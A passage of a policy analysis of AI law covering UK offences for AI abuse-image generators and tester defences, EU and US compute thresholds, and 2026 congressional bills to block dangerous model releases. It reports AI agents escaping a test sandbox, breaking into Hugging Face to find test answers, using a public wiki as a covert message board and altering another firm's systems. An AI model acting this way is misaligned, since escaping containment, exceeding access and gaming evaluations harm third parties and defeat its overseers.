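The exemption protects storage. A site that also runs the uploaded models on its own computers for visitors is arguably supplying a service itself, and would have to defend that service on its own facts. Another offence, in section 77 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, would cover anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of ten years. It was also not in force by 25 August 2026. It would cover cases that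 section 46A misses, because it would apply even if nobody built the model for abuse images, as long as the person running the service intends people to use it to make them.

### Why testers risked prosecution

To test a model's safeguards, a developer would normally try to defeat them. If the safeguards are meant to prevent child abuse images, a successful attempt produces an illegal image, and making it is a crime. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), acknowledged that developers could not carry out such tests for this reason. In the House of Lords on 27 November 2025, the government repeated that testers "could be liable to prosecution" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

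Section 46A adds a risk, because a charity or laboratory that downloads a fine-tuned model to study it would possess a generator. The organisation could use the defence that it acted to prevent or detect crime, but it would have to prove this at trial. Ofcom (the communications regulator) and the intelligence agencies have their own defences.

Testing whether a model will make fake nudes of adults is easier, because testers can use photographs of colleagues who have agreed, whereas children cannot give that consent. Developers can test separately whether a model will draw nudity and whether it will draw children, but a model that refuses each request in a simple test may still combine the two for a determined user.

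The Act lets ministers make regulations that create a defence to specified offences for people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology, as Hanson (2025) explained for the Home Office in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The government first planned a narrower power, limited to abuse images. The final version also covers other material connected with child abuse, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. According to the factsheet, the power can also let organisations possess generators to find out what these can do.

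The likely candidates are AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Ministers promised "rigorous conditions" and an expert group to advise on preventing leaks, protecting sensitive data and looking after the researchers who have to see the images. They must also consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within those governments' powers, according to a memorandum published by UK Parliament.

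The Act protects testers only once ministers have made the regulations and approved them individually, and a hobbyist or small research group may never get that approval. The caution is understandable, since offenders would readily claim a general defence for research. But a state that wanted a capability-based rule for this kind of harm would need such a scheme first, because the only ways to establish that a model can make abuse images are to make one or to infer it from other tests.

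### Testers in the United States

US federal law has no equivalent scheme for testers. It prohibits possessing realistic computer-made images of child abuse as well as photographs, and it does not exempt companies that are testing their models. A person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them has a defence, but this is little help to a laboratory that sends a model thousands of requests.

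The First Amendment gives American testers some protection that British testers lack. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on wholly invented images that were not obscene. But a model may reproduce a real child's face, and a tester cannot know which sort of image it will produce until the image appears. In February 2025, in *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects people who keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it would do little for an AI company, because it covers only possession at home.

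American prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company that tested in good faith and reported what it found. But American testers depend on that restraint, whereas an authorised British tester could use a statutory defence. British law is stricter on testers who make fake nudes of adults. Creating one without the person's consent is already a crime in Britain, while the Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing non-consensual intimate images, so an American who makes one in a closed test has not broken that law.

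### The European Union and the American states

In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add generating non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The ban bars companies from marketing AI systems to make such images, or marketing systems without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. It also bars businesses from using AI systems to make them. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

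For general tools, the EU ban is wider than section 66I because it also covers missing safeguards. A British prosecutor must first persuade a jury that a reasonable person would see the tool as supplied for making fake nudes, and the supplier's precautions matter only after that. Under the EU rule, a lack of precautions is enough, whatever the tool is for, so a general chatbot with weak filters could violate it. A company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but not prison.

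The EU rule may be narrower than Britain's for small files. The AI Act's prohibitions apply to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system, with separate duties for general-purpose models. Somebody who uploads only an add-on file could argue that it is not a system. That argument would fail in Britain, where "information in electronic form" is enough. The supplier of a complete system could not avoid the EU prohibitions by releasing it as open source, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices.

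American state laws differ in what triggers liability. Tennessee made it a crime in 2025 to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse material. This offence is close to section 46A, except that the prosecution must prove what the defendant knew. California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, lets victims and public lawyers sue over deepfake pornography services. They can also sue companies that keep supplying such a service after receiving evidence of what it does, which could include payment processors and web hosts.

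Existing law has also been useful. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that undressed people in photos, relying mainly on California's general law against unfair business practices. Several of the sites went offline. Such sites advertise what they do, so their purpose is rarely in doubt. It is usually harder to find the operators, who are often abroad and anonymous.

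### Enforcement and the scale of the problem

British police face the same difficulty. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how anonymity, dependence on platforms for data and international borders were hindering investigations into images made with Grok. Those investigations concern people who made pictures, but suppliers can hide in the same ways. No prosecution under section 66I appears to have been reported by early December 2026, which is not surprising after five months. The Home Office did not publish its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

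Section 46A was not yet in force in late August, so no one could have been prosecuted under it by then. Over the summer, someone selling a tool for making fake nudes of adults could therefore be charged, while someone selling a model for making child abuse images could not be charged under the offence written for it. The delay may let ministers protect testers before possessing a generator becomes a crime, but it also left this gap.

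The problem appears to be growing, based on figures from the Internet Watch Foundation. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from about 13 to 3,443. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reported that the foundation found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex, 98 percent showed girls.

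Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. A British service for under-18s received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of those fakes may have come from ordinary editing software.

These totals depend on what analysts look for and how they count. The charity counted 199 reports of AI material in the first ten months of 2024, but The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 193 for the whole year, so the two counts must use different definitions. The number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 in January to October 2024 to 5,560 in the same months of 2025, although the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086.

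None of these counts separates images made with specially trained models from images made with general ones, and this gap matters more for judging section 46A. An offence aimed at the makers of fine-tuned models and add-ons could reduce the supply of images if most come from those tools, but it will miss much of the supply if offenders can get what they want from a general model with its safeguards removed.

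## Compute thresholds in EU and US state law

Britain's image-generator offences depend on what a tool is for. For the largest general-purpose models, the European Union and several American states start with the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. That number is only a proxy for what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training the model.

### Estimating training compute

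The AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says it counts training operations because it thought it infeasible to list those tasks precisely. This count, known as training compute, combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, whereas testing a model's abilities requires a finished model and a method that everyone accepts.

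For many large language models, the guidelines give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is approximately 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the short chunks of text a model reads during training. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU threshold of 10^25.

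A developer can also calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the guidelines assume a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50 percent utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass 10^25 operations in a little over 23 days.

A model with fewer parameters can take more compute to train. The Commission's guidelines describe one model with 600 million parameters and another with 3.8 billion. The smaller one took more compute (1.3 × 10^23 operations against 7.5 × 10^22) because it was trained on about eleven times as many tokens. Only the smaller one exceeds 10^23 operations, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech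 is not general-purpose, however much compute it took to train.

The developer must also count its own later fine-tuning and the compute it used to generate private training data, including samples it threw away. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Unlike the old export limits on encryption key length, the count allows a margin of error. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

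### The EU's presumption

The July 2026 text of the European Commission's *Article 51* still set the EU threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider, normally the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so they can learn this, and have to give notice, before training has finished.

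A provider can send arguments against the classification with its notice, supported by evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it regards safeguards as part of what the classification requires. If the provider succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

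The threshold is a fixed number of operations, but it stands in for a standard that changes, because the Commission says that high-impact capabilities do not refer to any fixed level. As other developers release more capable models, a provider gains a stronger case for removing its own model from the class, even if that model is as good at breaking into computers as it was at release. This makes sense for a rule aimed at the leading companies, but it would be a strange way to decide which models are too dangerous to distribute.

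The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Designation therefore depends on both capability and reach, and reach is closer to a use-based trigger. The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

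Open-source developers whose models fall below the threshold get a limited exemption. They do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, so a developer that allows only research, or requires companies with many users to get a separate licence, loses the exemption. The licence may still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

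The exemption ends when a model is classified as posing systemic risk. An open-weight developer must then assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, even though it cannot monitor or update other people's copies. Developers that host their models have the same duty. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, whoever builds the model into a product sold there becomes the provider. A model can therefore reach European users through a small company that knows little about how it was trained.

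### Who is responsible for a modified model

The Commission did not want fine-tuning to turn thousands of people into providers. Under its guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they cannot find out or estimate that figure, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. Anyone who becomes a provider this way has duties that mainly cover the change they made. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission expects few people to reach the limit at present.

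The rule's limit is far too high to cover changes that remove a model's safeguards. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, the limit is 4 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning that model on ten million tokens to remove its refusals would take about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the limit. Someone who published the result would have no duties as the provider of a systemic-risk model. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original provider should anticipate changes below the limit in its own risk assessment, but nobody has to assess the altered copy.

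Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the compute threshold with a check of whether the change adds a risk or worsens an existing one. They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model so investigators can run the same tests on both versions. If only the modified version misbehaves, the modification is probably at fault. Their proposal would deal better with small but harmful changes, but everyone who fine-tunes a model would have to judge whether their change adds or worsens a risk, which the one-third rule doesn't require. It would also do little about someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals and publishes the copy anonymously.

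### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the end of July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

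The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of which were not yet in informal contact with the office.

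In early September OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, although the Act requires such reports without undue delay. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Before doing so, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments.

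A recall order would work much like Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter. It could make OpenAI or Anthropic switch off a hosted model for European users, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check the declared compute. The criticism is fair, because a compute threshold is hard to dispute only if someone other than the developer can see how many chips ran and for how long.

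### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the developer would have calculated the cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so a company could not have avoided the bill's requirements by owning its chips. If computing became cheap enough, the bill would not have covered a model even if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

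Crossing both thresholds did not by itself make a release unlawful. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but not harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

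The bill therefore used compute to determine which developers had to consider the danger of their models, and that danger to determine whether they could release them. Two models might each be trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million. If tests showed that the first gave a novice real help in making a nerve agent, and its developer had no effective safeguard, releasing it would probably have been unlawful. If the second reliably refused such requests and contained little knowledge of chemistry, its developer could have released it after doing the required testing and paperwork.

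The word "unreasonable" made the bill's standard difficult to apply. Before release, a developer would have had to predict what strangers could do with the model and how much it would help them. The state could have acted before a release, but two careful developers with the same test results could have reached opposite conclusions. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol and test against it, which would have given a court some evidence of how they had decided.

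Open-weight developers faced a greater risk because of how the bill treated fine-tuning. According to the National Law Review, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Any other fine-tuned version was a derivative of the original, and the ban covered derivatives too. So the original developer had to consider what would happen after someone removed the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The bill did not require the developer to be able to shut down copies outside its control, but the ban on releasing the model still applied.

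Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions.

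Newsom's first objection supports a wider law, though the bill's opponents mostly wanted a narrower one. It is also an argument against any compute threshold, including the one he accepted a year later. His second objection supports a use-based rule, which suits a system that approves loans much better than one that might help a stranger make a weapon.

### The laws that followed

On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning, but it doesn't forbid any release. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*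 (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a smaller company that trains above the threshold has to produce a shorter report. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, says in its *California tech legislation roundup* that the legislature removed several of SB 1047's testing and safety requirements. But a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it promises not to release models that reach a certain level of risk and then releases one, the state can fine it. An obvious weakness is that a company can reduce its chance of being fined by promising less.

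In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with duties similar to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

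| Law | Compute | Money test | Effect on release | In force | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, presumed systemic risk | None | Duties, though the Commission can order a withdrawal | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Vetoed | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for later violations |
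| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | None | January 2026 | $1 million a violation |
| RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | None | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, follows the same pattern but also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, whereas under the New York and California laws the public mostly has to rely on the company's own account.

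The penalties are small for companies of this size, because a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. SB 1047 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and its penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million or more for any of them. The state laws probably work mainly through publicity and the evidence they create, since a plaintiff injured by a model could cite a developer's broken safety promise in court.

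### A duty for hosting sites

A 2025 amendment to California's AI Transparency Act does forbid some distribution by sites that offer other people's models. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets people download a generative system's code or weights may not knowingly offer one that fails to place the disclosures the Act requires. The main one is a hidden, machine-readable mark in generated images, video and audio that identifies the system that made them. The Act does not cover text. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

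The trigger is unusual because it depends on both whether the model fails to mark its output and whether the site knows this. The model's capability and training compute are irrelevant. A site such as Hugging Face could comply by asking uploaders whether their models add the mark. But anyone who has the weights can remove the step that adds it, then upload the altered copy and give a false answer. The site would not break the rule until it knew the mark was missing, so the rule, like the British exemption for hosts, gives it little reason to test uploads itself.

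The Act requires the mark only from providers whose systems have more than one million monthly users, so a site would probably have to worry about only a few companies. SB 1000, which the legislature considered in the summer of 2026, proposed to remove the user threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the Act would then cover all generative systems. A hobbyist who published a small image model would have to add the same mark as a large company, and sites might respond by refusing uploads from people who could not prove compliance.

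### Does compute still track skill?

Distillation is the most direct way around a compute threshold, because a small model trained on a large one's answers can keep much of the larger model's skill. Under the EU guidelines, developers should not count the compute that trained the larger model. If a company spent 2 × 10^26 operations training the larger model, and 8 × 10^24 generating its answers and training the smaller one on them, the smaller model would fall below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but only after noticing that it was unusually capable. New York's 2025 bill would have covered a model distilled from a covered one if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute.

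Training a capable model also takes less compute than it used to. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it had trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and the formula counts only those 37 billion. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. The presumption would therefore not have covered V3, although it roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, on many tests.

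A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that shifting compute from training to use weakens rules based on training compute. Someone who downloads a model can make it more capable, within limits, by paying for more computing time, and a figure measured before release cannot include that spending.

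Efficient models can stay below a fixed threshold, while growing training budgets push many ordinary models over it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add a more stable number, about 14 to 16 a year. But a developer would then need to know how much compute its largest competitor had used, which companies usually keep secret.

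Supporters of compute thresholds have a good answer to much of this. The threshold only has to identify, before release and with little effort, which developers must check their models for danger, not which models are dangerous. A university laboratory can tell in a minute that a law starting at 10^26 operations does not apply to it, whereas a law based on capability would require every developer to run tests to find out whether it was covered. Legislators can also revise the number, and the AI Act requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology makes that necessary. California's process is slower because its technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

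That defence works for SB 53 and for the EU's testing duties, but not for a ban based on compute alone. SB 1047 did not propose such a ban, though its critics sometimes wrote as if it did. Its compute threshold had only the limited role that supporters of thresholds have in mind, and the harder decision about whether a model could be released depended on whether it posed an "unreasonable risk".

### Regulating companies by size

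Another possibility is to apply the rules to companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating developers that spend very large amounts on AI research, for example $1 billion a year. They argue that many of the risks come from how a company works, including how it uses models internally and protects its research, rather than from one finished model. Companies would also find it harder to avoid the rules by splitting their training between several models, each just below a compute threshold.

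California and New York already combine compute and revenue thresholds, applying their heaviest duties only to developers that meet both. Revenue is easy to check from audited accounts, and a revenue threshold exempts small companies that could not pay for a safety department. But a company's revenue may have little to do with the danger of what it distributes. The small-business exemption in the first Texas bill had a similar flaw.

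The revenue threshold is also more likely to cover hosted models than open-weight ones. A successful host charges its customers, so its revenue grows with use. A laboratory that gives its weights away may earn very little from a model that millions of people have downloaded, and may stay below $500 million unless it has a rich parent company. Someone who removes the model's safeguards and uploads the new copy may have no revenue.

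## Bills in Congress to license or block model releases

The legislatures of California and New York passed bills that would have forbidden dangerous releases, but their governors accepted only reporting requirements. Support for forbidding such releases grew in Congress during 2026. Members of both parties, and the AI company Anthropic, drafted bills that would let the federal government block a model because of the danger it poses, whatever its developer intended.

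### What moved Congress

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with their refusals weakened. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, several models working together, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor, escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for the test answers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

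Two days later, House members introduced two bills on dangerous models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, connects that bill to the break-in. The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, was already in progress. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says its text reflects seven weeks of work. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors include Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who had joined Lieu in June in asking what evidence supported the export order on Claude. Within six weeks, these members had seen the government restrict a model without giving reasons and a laboratory lose control of its own test.

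The only general federal check on releases was voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. In early August the administration reportedly finished the review scheme the order called for, but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the scheme voluntary in name only.

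The scheme apparently covers hosted models but not open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy's example is Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during security testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test that version less.

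### Six proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three newest texts: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Its table also includes the two July bills and Anthropic's draft.

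| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Commerce Secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | Introduced in the House on 23 July and sent to two committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A government finding that it is dangerous | The Commerce Department | Backed by Lori Trahan, without Obernolte |
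| SAFE AI Act | Unacceptable danger, judged against government safety standards | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Lack of prior approval | The new Commerce regulator | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Risk of catastrophic harm | The federal government | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Company proposal, under revision |

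None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July version covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have extra duties, such as an annual audit. The heaviest duties would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that gives its weights away and earns almost nothing would avoid the extra duties, but the power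 to halt a model would apply to developers of every size.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a covered model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

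- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This may make the power easier to use than it sounds, because only the risk has to be present or impending, and the deaths could come later. A model that could teach a novice to make a pathogen arguably presents that risk on the day of release, even if the novice would need a year to succeed. A developer would reply that "imminent" should keep its ordinary meaning. If a court agreed, the power would be of little use against open weights, because many people would already have copies by the time an attack was close.

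The Act also doesn't count a model's answer if similar information is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a library book, but apparently not a rival's chatbot. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued in 2023 that policymakers should look at marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what closed models and tools such as web search already provide. Excluding other models would weaken Anthropic's argument in June that other public models could find the same software flaws. But the clause on weapons refers only to help that is "not publicly available", so a developer could still argue that a model anyone can download makes the help public.

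A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

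Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The Act would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That may not prevent another order like Lutnick's, since an official could again cite the risk he cited, use by foreign military intelligence.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body with continuing access to their records. The organisation would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but an unfavourable finding would not by itself halt a release.

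The July text would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is a flaw because dangerous models could fall below the threshold as training became more efficient, and only Congress could then bring them back under the bill.

Publishing weights counts as deployment under the Act because it makes a model available for others to use, modify or copy. Releasing the weights of a model that was previously only hosted can also count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report. A covered developer that hosted a model first and released its weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, would probably have to report twice.

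The summary contains no rule that would make a developer compensate people harmed by someone who downloaded its model. The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, but would preserve generally applicable laws. A victim could therefore still sue for ordinary negligence, but it would be hard to prove that the developer should have foreseen a stranger's crime.

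Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version would not override stronger state laws. It also sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan, a Democrat, has said she is still talking to Obernolte, the Republican who led the July bill with her.

### Approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer release a model unless the government found a reason to stop it, whereas the MONITOR Act would require approval first. Under the MONITOR Act, a slow regulator would therefore delay the release, and if weights are speech, the approval requirement would be a prior restraint. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. Both bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

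The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. These tests would at least give the government a chance to notice a problem like OpenAI's in July. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Developers would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

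Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties, emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger", and freedom for states to go further. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three newest bills but criticise its timing. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

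SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That clearly fits the break-in at Hugging Face, which neither OpenAI nor any customer had asked for. How far the rule covers deliberate misuse depends on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended whenever the developer didn't want it, the developer would be liable for most crimes committed with its model. If it is unintended only when nobody asked for it, the developer would not be liable under this rule when a criminal told the model to attack a hospital.

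The broad reading would be especially hard on open-weight developers because it might also make them liable for copies that strangers had fine-tuned. The narrow reading would affect them much less, though a court would still have to decide whether a heavily altered copy counts as their model. The rule as described is aimed at autonomous accidents, so it would be unfair to assume that SAFE makes developers liable for every fine-tuned copy.

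The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia reports that the government could order the restriction or shutdown. A host can keep the ability to shut a model down because every copy runs on computers it controls or rents, but nobody can keep it for weights that others have downloaded. A strict reading would therefore forbid publishing the weights of a covered model. California's SB 1047 avoided that result by requiring a shutdown ability only for copies under the developer's control.

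*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. A company would have to challenge a block in federal court. The senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

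### Anthropic's draft

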